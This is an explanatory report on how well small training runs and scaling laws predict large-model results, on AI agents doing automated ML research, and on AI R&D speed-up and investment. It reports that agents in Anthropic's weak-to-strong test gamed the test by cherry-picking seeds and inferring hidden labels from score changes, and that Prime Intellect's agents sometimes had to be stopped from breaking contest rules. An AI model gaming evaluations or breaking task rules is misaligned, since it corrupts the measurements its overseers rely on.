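R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training a model with 8 billion parameters closely matched the next 50,000. It predicted that the model would level off at solving 64.5% of problems, and the actual figure was near 65%. An ordinary power law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

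The curves also identified settings that led early and ended lower.

| Setting | Chip-hours to reach half of the gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size 512 | 2,818 | 60.5% |
| Batch size 2,048 | 10,909 | 64.5% |
| Answers of up to 14,000 tokens | 2,542 | 61.0% |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 64.5% |

After 4,000 chip-hours, the fitted curves imply that the small-batch run has made 65% of its eventual gain and the large-batch run only 15%. A researcher who compared scores at that point would probably choose the small batch. But the large batch's ceiling is about 4 points higher, and Khatri and colleagues estimate a 2-point margin of error from three repeated runs, so the reversal is probably real.

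This forecast used the first half of a run to predict the second half, on the same model and data. It therefore saves much less compute than the GPT-4 forecast and doesn't show how well the method would work on a larger model. The curve also can't predict when training will become unstable. The team's starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 chip-hours, and one based on DeepSeek's after about 6,000. Training usually became unstable once 10% to 15% of answers hit the length limit, which made that share a useful warning sign.

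A method's value can also depend on which other methods it is combined with. Doing the final layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early recipe, but made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the researchers had added their other improvements. It helped again in a larger mixture-of-experts model. Testing it only on the smaller model with the full recipe would have suggested leaving it out.

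### Why Kaplan's rule was wrong

The most damaging known forecasting error concerns how to divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later put the power at about 0.50, so model size and text would each grow 3.2-fold. Their rule is often called the Chinchilla law, after the model they trained to test it. The correction accounts for about a sixth of the past gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed.

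*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's procedure in over 900 runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, and then corrected it in stages. It started from Kaplan's unadjusted figure of 0.88 because the published 0.73 includes a later correction for batch size.

| Procedure | Power for model size |
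|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The three large corrections all concern small models. Leaving out the last layer, which turns a model's internal values into predictions, undercounts the compute by about 10% in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens at every model size, which is more than some of the smallest models should have trained on in total. Kaplan's fixed batch size left small models with only a few hundred updates. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate schedule, which turned out to matter little.

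Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to Kaplan leaving out embedding parameters, which represent individual word fragments and make up a large part of a very small model. They assumed Hoffmann's law was true, simulated models in Kaplan's size range, counted parameters as Kaplan did, and got a power of 0.74 to 0.78. The two explanations are compatible, since one starts from Kaplan's unadjusted figure and the other from the published 0.73.

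The original fit gave no sign of the error. A straight line explained 99.9% of the variation in Porian and colleagues' reproduction, and the 95% interval for the exponent ran from 0.82 to 0.85. More small runs of the same kind would only have made researchers more confident in the wrong answer. Testing the rule on a larger model could have revealed the problem.

The repair needed only models below 1 billion parameters, which suggests that small runs could have given the right answer from the start. But Porian and colleagues knew what the answer should be, and researchers without that target might have stopped at 0.60, after two sensible corrections. Hoffmann's own result seems less fragile, since Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that its main conclusions hold despite sizable errors in the parameter counts.

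### The forecast that mixture of experts would stop helping

A forecast can also fail when the measurements are sound. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models, including dense ones and three kinds that send each token to one of up to 512 experts. Apart from an adjustment for very small and very large numbers of experts, their law has the form

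log L = −α·log N − β·log M + γ·log N·log M + δ

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters each token uses and M is the number of experts. Adding experts lowers the loss as long as β − γ·log N is positive. Because γ is positive too, the benefit shrinks as models grow and disappears when log N = β/γ.

For the best of the three methods, β is 0.108 and γ is 0.009, which puts the cutoff at about 10^12 (a trillion) parameters. Using unrounded values, Clark and colleagues got 937 billion for this method, and 85 billion and 83 billion for the other two. These figures are very sensitive to error. Raising γ by 5% would lower the first cutoff from a trillion to about 270 billion.

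A larger problem was that every model trained on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. At the cutoff of 937 billion parameters, that is 0.14 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under Hoffmann's rule. Clark and colleagues warned that the cutoffs depended heavily on the amount of training and would probably rise with more training.

Krajewski and colleagues let training length vary and found a growing gain, and they can explain Clark's earlier forecast. If models keep growing while the amount of text stays fixed, they all end up badly undertrained, and dense models then do better. Clark's prediction may have been right for these undertrained models, but sensible developers wouldn't build them.

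Krajewski's law is also an extrapolation, and most of its experiments used 64 times as many expert parameters as a dense layer. As a modest check, the researchers fitted it without the best-performing 20% of their models. The coefficients hardly changed, and the typical error rose only from 0.015 to 0.019. The direct comparison by Tian and colleagues, described earlier, is stronger evidence that the gain grows.

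Small runs used to forecast a large one should vary whatever will change in the large run. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines scaling laws fitted to runs that all have the same ratio of training text to parameters. When these laws were used to predict runs with other ratios, Hoffmann's formula explained 78% of the variation on average and Kaplan's explained 50%.

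### From loss to useful ability

A developer who can forecast loss accurately may still be unable to predict what the model will be able to do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published data on how task scores change as pretraining loss falls. The scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. OpenAI saw a trend reverse with GPT-4, which did much better on a task where the company's earlier models had got worse as they grew.

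The irregularity matters less for comparing methods than for predicting abilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models trained on the same data had the same abilities whenever they had the same loss, even if they differed in size or design. If that holds generally, a method that reaches every level of loss with less compute also reaches every ability with less compute, so researchers can compare methods without forecasting abilities.

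When the data change, the shortcut fails and researchers have to compare scores on actual tasks, as Magnusson and colleagues did. But some tasks give no useful signal in small models.

Outsiders can't check how well either kind of forecast works for current frontier models. OpenAI published a comparison of forecast and result for GPT-4, but its public accounts of GPT-4.5, a later and larger model, don't include a similar one.

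### Predicting which ideas will work

Some researchers are trying to replace small runs with language models that predict results from a description of the idea. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas with known benchmark results. GPT-5 picked the better idea 61.1% of the time. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 30% before training on such pairs and 77.1% afterward.

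The trained model's score is close to the 80% that Magnusson and colleagues got from small training runs, but the tasks aren't comparable. The pairs of ideas come from published results, so they leave out most ideas that failed. They also show which idea did better on a benchmark, not which gain would persist with more compute. Picking a winner doesn't measure the size of the gain, and *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) points out that it shows which idea a model prefers but not by how much.

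Such a forecaster could still be useful for screening ideas before the first test. If a larger share of the ideas tested were good, fewer of the winners would be false positives.

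## What automated research has found and whether it held at larger scale

AI agents ran more than ten thousand training experiments in public projects during the first half of 2026. They found many changes that help small models, but people have tried only a few of these in larger models.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy gave an AI agent the code for nanochat, his project for training small language models. The agent changed the code, trained a 12-layer model for about five minutes, checked whether the loss had fallen, and repeated this for two days. Fortune reported that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes.

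Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a 24-layer model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the time to train it to GPT-2's level fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. That is a 1.12x speedup, or about 0.6% per change.

Both models are tiny by current standards. *Nanochat*, programmerraja's guide to the code, gives training times of about five minutes for the smaller model and two hours on eight H100 chips for the larger. If both times are for the same chips, the larger model takes about 24 times as much compute. An earlier version of the larger model took 4.3 × 10^19 FLOPs, and the largest current runs use over two million times that.

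Karpathy's result shows that gains can transfer across a modest increase in model size. But he reported a speed-up at only one larger size, so it isn't clear whether the gain was growing or shrinking as models got larger. A combined result can also hide individual changes that had stopped helping. Nanochat also makes transfer easier than usual because it calculates the width, learning rate, batch size and training length from the number of layers.

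Critics in an online discussion argued that ordinary parameter search would have found most of the changes faster. Bayesian optimisation, for example, uses past results to choose which settings to try next, and can find a better batch size without a language model. Karpathy replied that an agent can rewrite any part of the code, but conceded that without more specific instructions it mostly does something like tuning.

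In a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in the code of the NanoGPT speedrun. The agent did more tuning but also added new components to the model, using ideas from other people's work. The training time fell to 1.65 hours.

If the critics are right about the first round, its gains came mostly from fixing nanochat's poor tuning. Such gains run out once the settings are close to optimal. Another commenter worried that five-minute runs favour changes that speed up early learning. The changes still helped in the much longer two-hour test, which partly answers this concern.

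### Contests with small models

Other groups have used agents on the NanoGPT speedrun and similar tasks. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an evolutionary search in which a language model repeatedly modifies the best-performing ideas so far. The search found a training recipe that took 19.7 minutes and beat the nanoGPT baseline, but that baseline was weak, since people in the speedrun had reached 1.43 minutes by March. The search also found a post-training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning.

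By April 2026, four of the speedrun's 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. All four were fairly shallow improvements, such as faster code for one calculation, but so were many recent human records. One agent also found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

The largest of these searches used a version of the contest that fixes the model and data and lets contestants change only the optimizer and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by two agents, one running GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7. They did about 10,000 runs on a 124-million-parameter model, using about 14,000 H200 hours. Their best result was reaching the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

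That is 2% fewer steps, which may not mean 2% less compute, because the contest doesn't limit the time each step takes and some methods in the winning combination add work to every step.

The search also shows that automated research can use a lot of compute without testing anything at scale. An H200 does roughly 10^15 FLOPs a second at full speed, so the whole search used at most about 5 × 10^22 FLOPs. This is about as much as the largest public comparison of Muon with AdamW used. But the average run used at most 5 × 10^18 FLOPs, so the same compute could have gone into one run 10,000 times larger.

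The agents were good at combining published methods and tuning them. For a while, the researchers accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, and under that rule neither agent improved on the baseline. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it breaking the rules.

The agents were wrong to reject some methods. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, and the GPT-5.5 agent stopped some runs before the learning rate had come down, so the method's final loss was not yet clear. According to Prime Intellect, the agents gave up on the Soap optimizer too early in the first round, but by the last round both agents' best combinations included a form of it. The agents had a chance to correct such mistakes because people kept restarting the search and other contestants kept publishing new methods.

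Prime Intellect later ran 18 models on the same contest for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, in 153 runs of up to eight days on eight H200s each. The company said it had no strong conviction that methods found this way would scale or that anyone would use them in real training. According to the company, the laboratories' own tests are even smaller. In Anthropic's test, an AI optimises a model on ordinary processors, and in OpenAI's, it has one H100 for less than a day.

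Recursive, a company that builds automated research systems, reported a larger gain in June 2026 in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*. Its system had to train the best small language model possible on a small compute budget. The system lowered the loss from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte of text and reached the old record loss 1.3x faster. Dozens of people and hundreds of their agents had set the old record, according to AI Engineer (2026), which summarised a talk on the results.

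The winning method added information about common groups of two or three tokens to the model's attention layers. A contestant in the NanoGPT speedrun had already set a record with a similar method for pairs of tokens. Recursive's own improvement in the speedrun was much smaller, reducing the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. Even at full speed, eight H100s do only about 6 × 10^17 FLOPs in that time.

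Recursive chose these tasks because they have clear scores, little random variation and fast feedback. The same features make them poor evidence about frontier training, where one result can take weeks and some failures appear only in large models. A 1.3x gain would be valuable if it held at larger scale, but neither contest tests that.

### Anthropic's test on a production model

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only answers from a weaker one. This problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, and each training run took less than two hours. Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on a commercial model.

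The measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(score of the student − score of the weak teacher) / (score of a student trained on correct answers − score of the weak teacher)

If the weak teacher scored 60% and a student trained on correct answers scored 80%, recovering 0.23 of the gap would mean a score of 64.6%, and recovering 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they had far more working time and could invent new methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones.

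The agents could also submit as many answers to the test as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others worked out the correct labels for individual examples by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the test was patched. The 0.97 is therefore less informative than the results on tasks the agents had not worked on.

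Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming, retuning only the settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's initial predictions, which were much worse for code.

The production test used a third method, which had a recovered share of 0.78 on the original task. It estimates how likely each of the weak teacher's labels is to be right, then trains the student on the corrected labels. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

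The method needs the model's initial preferences between two answers to be strong enough to correct bad labels, and on the production data they weren't. The team suspects it asked for these preferences in the wrong way, since it tried only a one-token choice. The failure may therefore have come more from the new data or the implementation than from the larger scale. Nobody has reported trying the 0.97 method on a production model.

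Tests on small models probably missed some good ideas too. Wen and colleagues found that methods using reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models, but they think these methods might work on more capable ones.

### Use in frontier models

The clearest published case of an AI discovery used in frontier training is from Google DeepMind. In 2025 it reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and improve programs, had found a faster way to do one of the matrix calculations used to train Gemini. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

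Improvements like this one mostly avoid the question of whether a small-scale gain holds at larger scale. The faster program gives the same answer as the slower one, so engineers can time it on the matrix sizes a large model uses without training the model. The same is true of Recursive's third result, in which it closed 18% of the remaining gap to the estimated best possible speed on 235 tasks of writing fast code for chips. But these improvements make the same arithmetic run faster, so they aren't algorithmic gains in the sense used here.

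OpenAI described a case closer to ordinary training research in July 2026, when it said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the model's 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution. Saving time is also different from finding a better method, and the claim concerns a smaller model.

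| System | Typical experiment | Gain | Largest published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's autoresearch, first round | 12-layer model, about 5 minutes | 1.12x faster training | 24-layer model, about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs |
| Evolutionary search, January 2026 | small GPT, about 20 minutes | faster than the nanoGPT baseline | training runs of about 20 minutes |
| Prime Intellect's agents | 124 million parameters, 1.4 chip-hours | 2% fewer steps | the same model |
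| Recursive, small compute budget | small language model | 1.3x faster to the same loss | the same task |
| Recursive, NanoGPT speedrun | under 80 seconds on eight chips | 3% less time | the same task |
| Anthropic's agents, best method | 4-billion-parameter student | 0.97 of the gap, against 0.23 | new tasks |
| Anthropic's agents, label-correction method | 4-billion-parameter student | 0.78 of the gap | Claude Sonnet 4, no clear gain |
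| AlphaEvolve | timing one calculation | 1% less training time | Gemini |

Only two of the table's eight rows include a test on a commercial model. One involved a calculation that engineers could time directly, and the other found no clear gain. Of the methods in the table that change how a model learns, only Karpathy's 20 tweaks have a confirmed gain in a larger model.

### What agents do with open questions

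All the systems in the table had a score to improve. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested agents on a task that looks easier, reproducing past speed-ups from the NanoGPT speedrun using descriptions of the improvements. The leading models of 2025 struggled even with detailed hints. Within a year agents were setting new records in the speedrun itself, so the benchmark's early results are weak evidence about current models.

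In a harder test, Kirgis and colleagues took the main research questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who wrote the original papers to grade the results. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is working on data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model use, and further credits for running experiments.

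The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But neither made much progress on its question, and the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' main weakness was how they used small experiments. They started with sensible hypotheses, close to those of the human authors, but rejected them after tests on tiny, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Because the agents tried their most ambitious idea first, each hasty rejection pushed them towards a weaker one. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped.

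Their own reviewing software never accepted either paper, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than producing it. They also note that because both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

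Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one experiment, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Stronger models have come out since. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. If most of it consists of improving a known score, as in the contests, agents could contribute a great deal without getting better at open-ended research.

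### How much AI speeds up one laboratory

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. It relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

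In an 11-week assessment, METR's researchers plotted the scores of Anthropic's models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and compared the slope before and after October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that the later slope was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

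The result depends on how the benchmarks are analysed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives METR's range of estimates as 1.1x to 2.9x, and says the figure falls to 1.4x when the data include models from other companies. With AI responsible for 80% of the gain, a 1.4x speed-up would mean only 1.3x due to AI. Infobae adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

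This estimate partly measures results at frontier scale, because the index scores finished models, including three that Anthropic had trained between July and October and not released. A method that worked in small tests but failed in the full run wouldn't raise those scores. But the index can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data or more reinforcement learning, and it doesn't show whether small experiments had predicted the improvements.

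The speed-up seems to come mostly from faster work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The estimate is therefore poor evidence about whether methods invented by agents transfer, since people were still choosing much of what to test at scale.

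Measuring only how much faster people work gives very different numbers. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If research labour had grown 12-fold, the production function described earlier, with equal weights, would give a pace of 3.5x at r = 0 and 2.6x at r = −0.4, both above AI Futures' 1.7x. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and faster work in October would hardly have affected models that had finished training by then.

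The survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) more usefully asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. In the same production function at r = 0, losing that much compute would slow progress by a factor of 1.2, and losing that many staff by a factor of 1.3. By this rough measure, the agents speed up progress by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3, well below what AI Futures estimates for Anthropic.

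OpenAI also reports that agents' estimated success on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that such data from real work show much slower improvement than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. His argument adds to the doubt about relying on benchmarks with easily checked answers, but it doesn't directly contradict METR's figure, because the length of task an agent can finish is different from the rate at which a company's models improve.

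AI Futures used to prefer forecasts based on how much AI speeds up work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) favoured extrapolating the speedup for software engineers, assuming that the part above 1x doubles at a steady rate, so that 1.5x becomes 2x and then 3x. METR's assessment gave AI Futures an estimate based on the models themselves, and all the forecasters then moved their expected date for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to 2027.

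METR also saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data, according to an extract in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR added that it wasn't confident in this view, which had changed several times.

This is mild evidence against a tight limit in the near term, but a 1.7x speed-up is too small to show whether there is a limit further on.

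METR had access to Anthropic's historical data on algorithmic efficiency, which could help show how much methods had improved apart from growth in compute. But Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish said publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap.

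## Whether early results have brought in money for larger runs

Public contests can't show whether the gains that AI agents find will hold in large models, but such gains could still speed up AI by attracting money for larger tests. This is the investment version of the early-signal view. Five episodes since 2012 roughly fit it, with early results coming first and money for larger tests following.

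| Early result | Money or compute that followed | Delay | Larger result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, autumn 2012 | Google bought its authors' company for $44 million | about five months | far more accurate image networks by 2015, some from rival groups |
| DeepMind's Atari system, December 2013 | Google bought DeepMind for about $500 million or more | one month after publication | AlphaGo beat a leading Go player in 2016 |
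| GPT-2, February 2019 | Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI | five months | GPT-3, 2020 |
| OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, September 2024 | OpenAI used over ten times the training compute for o3 | seven months to o3's release | o3 did much better in mathematics and coding |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1, around the start of 2025 | large US companies announced bigger budgets for data centres | days to weeks | no public comparison |

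### Buying the researchers

AlexNet ran on two gaming graphics cards, but it won the leading image-recognition contest of its day by a wide margin, so buyers could see that the method worked. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had built it with two graduate students, and the Chinese company Baidu offered all three $12 million to join the company. Hinton held an auction instead. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind took part, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). The three researchers stopped the bidding at $44 million, while it was still rising, because they wanted to work for Google.

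Google had recently given Hinton's group $600,000 for research, according to the University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013). It then paid about 70 times as much for Hinton's company, whose main asset was its three people. Larger image networks brought further gains over the next three years, but Google was not the only one to build them. Oxford researchers built VGG, and Microsoft, which had twice dropped out of the auction for the company, built ResNet.

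DeepMind raised its first money before it had any results. In 2010 the investor Peter Thiel and his firm put in £1.4 million, after the founder Demis Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet him. DeepMind later built a system that learned to play Atari games, and Google's Larry Page wanted to buy the company after seeing a demonstration. Google bought DeepMind on 26 January 2014 for around $500 million, according to USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), while Metz and colleagues report an offer of $650 million.

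The Atari result helped to sell DeepMind, but it was only part of what Google was buying. Braun (2014), a blog post from the time of the sale, pointed to the company's unusually strong pool of researchers, and MIT Technology Review described how technology companies were competing to hire such people. Facebook also wanted DeepMind. AlphaGo's later success doesn't show that the Atari method scaled, because AlphaGo combined neural networks and reinforcement learning with a search through possible moves.

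### Microsoft refuses, then invests

Microsoft twice had to decide whether to back a much larger project at OpenAI. In August 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the company for help with a system to play the video game Dota 2. He estimated it would need about $300 million of compute at list prices, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026). Microsoft had already sold OpenAI $60 million of compute for $10 million. Its executives doubted a breakthrough was near, though one feared OpenAI would leave for Amazon and take its next innovation there.

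Microsoft turned the request down. Jason Zander, who worked on its cloud business, wrote that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter", according to court records collected by GeekWire. OpenAI went to Google for the chips. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, after OpenAI had released GPT-2.

GPT-2 probably helped OpenAI secure Microsoft's investment. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a deposition that he and the technology chief, Kevin Scott, had found OpenAI's work on Transformers and language models more promising than other approaches. But he said this years later, after GPT had become a success. The public parts of Scott's email from June 2019, a month before the deal, are mostly about Google (Nadella and Scott, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*). Scott wrote that Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million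 parameters, because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google was meanwhile putting such models into its products, and one measure of how well its search engine answered questions had risen by 10 percentage points. Nadella forwarded the email as a good explanation of why he wanted to invest.

A fairly small language model therefore influenced a billion-dollar decision, which supports the investment version. But Google, a competitor, had built that model, and Scott was worried because it already worked in Google's products. OpenAI also needed money because Elon Musk, its main backer, had left in 2018. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected the real return to come from selling cloud services.

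Microsoft's investment helped produce a larger run. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided and released it about a year after the investment. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and could do many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, a large improvement on GPT-2. The commercial return took longer. Altman told staff in 2022 that OpenAI needed to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, of up to $10 billion.

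By the time Microsoft and OpenAI announced their $10 billion deal, Microsoft's decisions no longer depended on small experiments, because its board was looking at a business plan and a model that OpenAI had already trained at frontier scale. In August 2022 OpenAI showed Bill Gates and several Microsoft executives GPT-4, which answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on an advanced biology test. A month before the deal was announced, Microsoft's board received a projection of a $92 billion return, according to The Next Web.

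### Reasoning models and DeepSeek

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is probably the best recent example of an early result leading to much more compute. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies were still spending little on this stage of training, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. He expected spending to rise quickly to hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI said in April 2025 that o3 had used more than ten times the training compute of o1. In July, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining.

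The extra spending produced better models, at least at first. But the early result came from models that already had a very strong base, so laboratories weren't extrapolating from anything like a five-minute run. They also supported the larger runs mostly by allocating compute they controlled. No laboratory has published a full account of those allocation decisions.

DeepSeek's V3 needed only about a tenth of the usual compute. In late January 2025 investors briefly concluded that AI would need less hardware, and Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day. But in early February Alphabet announced about $75 billion of capital spending for the year and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above their 2024 spending.

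Those announcements refute the prediction that better methods would cut spending at once, but they don't show that DeepSeek caused the increase. On 3 January, before R1 came out, Microsoft announced a plan to spend $80 billion on AI data centres, and companies arrange sites and power for such projects long in advance. Chips were also scarce, demand for AI services was growing and each company feared falling behind the others.

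It is also unclear whether DeepSeek's methods have helped in larger runs. Epoch AI expected V3's main innovations, such as a more compact way of storing earlier text, to help at unprecedented scale. Moonshot used a very similar design for Kimi K2, but trained it with about as much compute as V3. American laboratories haven't said how much they have used these methods.

### Funded failures and neglected successes

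Lists of successful investments, like lists of successful methods, are biased because they leave out failures. In 2013, Vicarious announced that its software, loosely modelled on the brain, could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites used to keep out bots. The software needed few training examples. The company raised $40 million in 2014 from investors including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but its approach never rivalled ordinary neural networks at large scale. The company then turned to industrial robots, and Alphabet bought it in 2022 for a reported $100 million.

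A company can also put a lot of compute behind the wrong version of a good idea. In mid-2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on unlabelled images from YouTube, and part of the network learned to respond to cats. Metz and colleagues put the network's accuracy at 16%. A few months later AlexNet did far better on image recognition with two graphics cards and labelled photographs, and most researchers adopted its approach. Google was right to bet on neural networks, but the method it had scaled up was soon out of date.

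The US Navy funded Frank Rosenblatt's work on the perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s. This money came too soon, because a perceptron with one trainable layer can't learn to recognise when exactly one of two inputs is on, however much compute it gets. Critics described such limits in 1969 and support shrank, although research continued. Networks with more layers don't have this limit, but they received too little money. In the 1990s and 2000s, they often did no better than simpler methods on the small datasets and slow computers of the time.

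Neural networks had some funding before 2012. The Conversation credits CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, with giving Hinton and others the time and money to continue when few people were paying attention. But a funder who judged the method only by its results on small problems had little reason to support it. AlexNet's design resembled networks that Yann LeCun had built for reading handwriting more than a decade earlier, and much of the difference was compute and data. Funders who paid for larger runs only after strong early results would miss this kind of method.

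### Money before results

Recursive, the company whose small-model results appear in the previous section, raised its money before publishing any of them. In April 2026 it was four months old and had about 20 staff. Its funding round had already reached at least $500 million, and investors had offered more than it could accept, according to The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million*. The final figure in May was $650 million, at a valuation of $4.65 billion.

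GV, one of Recursive's lead investors, argued in *Recursive Superintelligence* that the industry needed new routes to progress alongside pretraining and that Recursive was building one. Recursive published its first results on 11 June. Investors had already committed their money by then, so the 1.3x gain Recursive reported in a five-minute training task can't have attracted it.

Seven weeks later the company signed a $410 million computing contract with Amazon. Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, cited the June results in the announcement (Amazon, 2026). The results may have helped with the terms, but the contract mostly turned the May investment into compute. Dina (2026) reports in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* that the contract took up about two-thirds of the money raised. The company called it the smallest such deal it would sign.

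The contract is large enough for serious tests. If an hour on a chip like Nvidia's H100 costs $2.50 and the chip runs at 40% of full speed, $410 million buys about 2 × 10^26 FLOPs. That is enough for one or two runs as large as the biggest today, by Forethought's estimate, or for 100 to 200 near-frontier experiments, each 1% of that size. But the contract covers several years, and Amazon's announcement describes running many research loops in parallel, so Recursive may instead use the compute for many more, smaller experiments.

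Other companies have raised money on similarly little public evidence. The exception in the table is Cognition, which sells an AI software engineer and already had substantial revenue.

| Company and date | Money raised | What it had shown in public |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI, October 2025 | $2 billion at an $8 billion valuation | no frontier model; it hoped to release one the next year |
| Recursive, May 2026 | $650 million at $4.65 billion | no research results |
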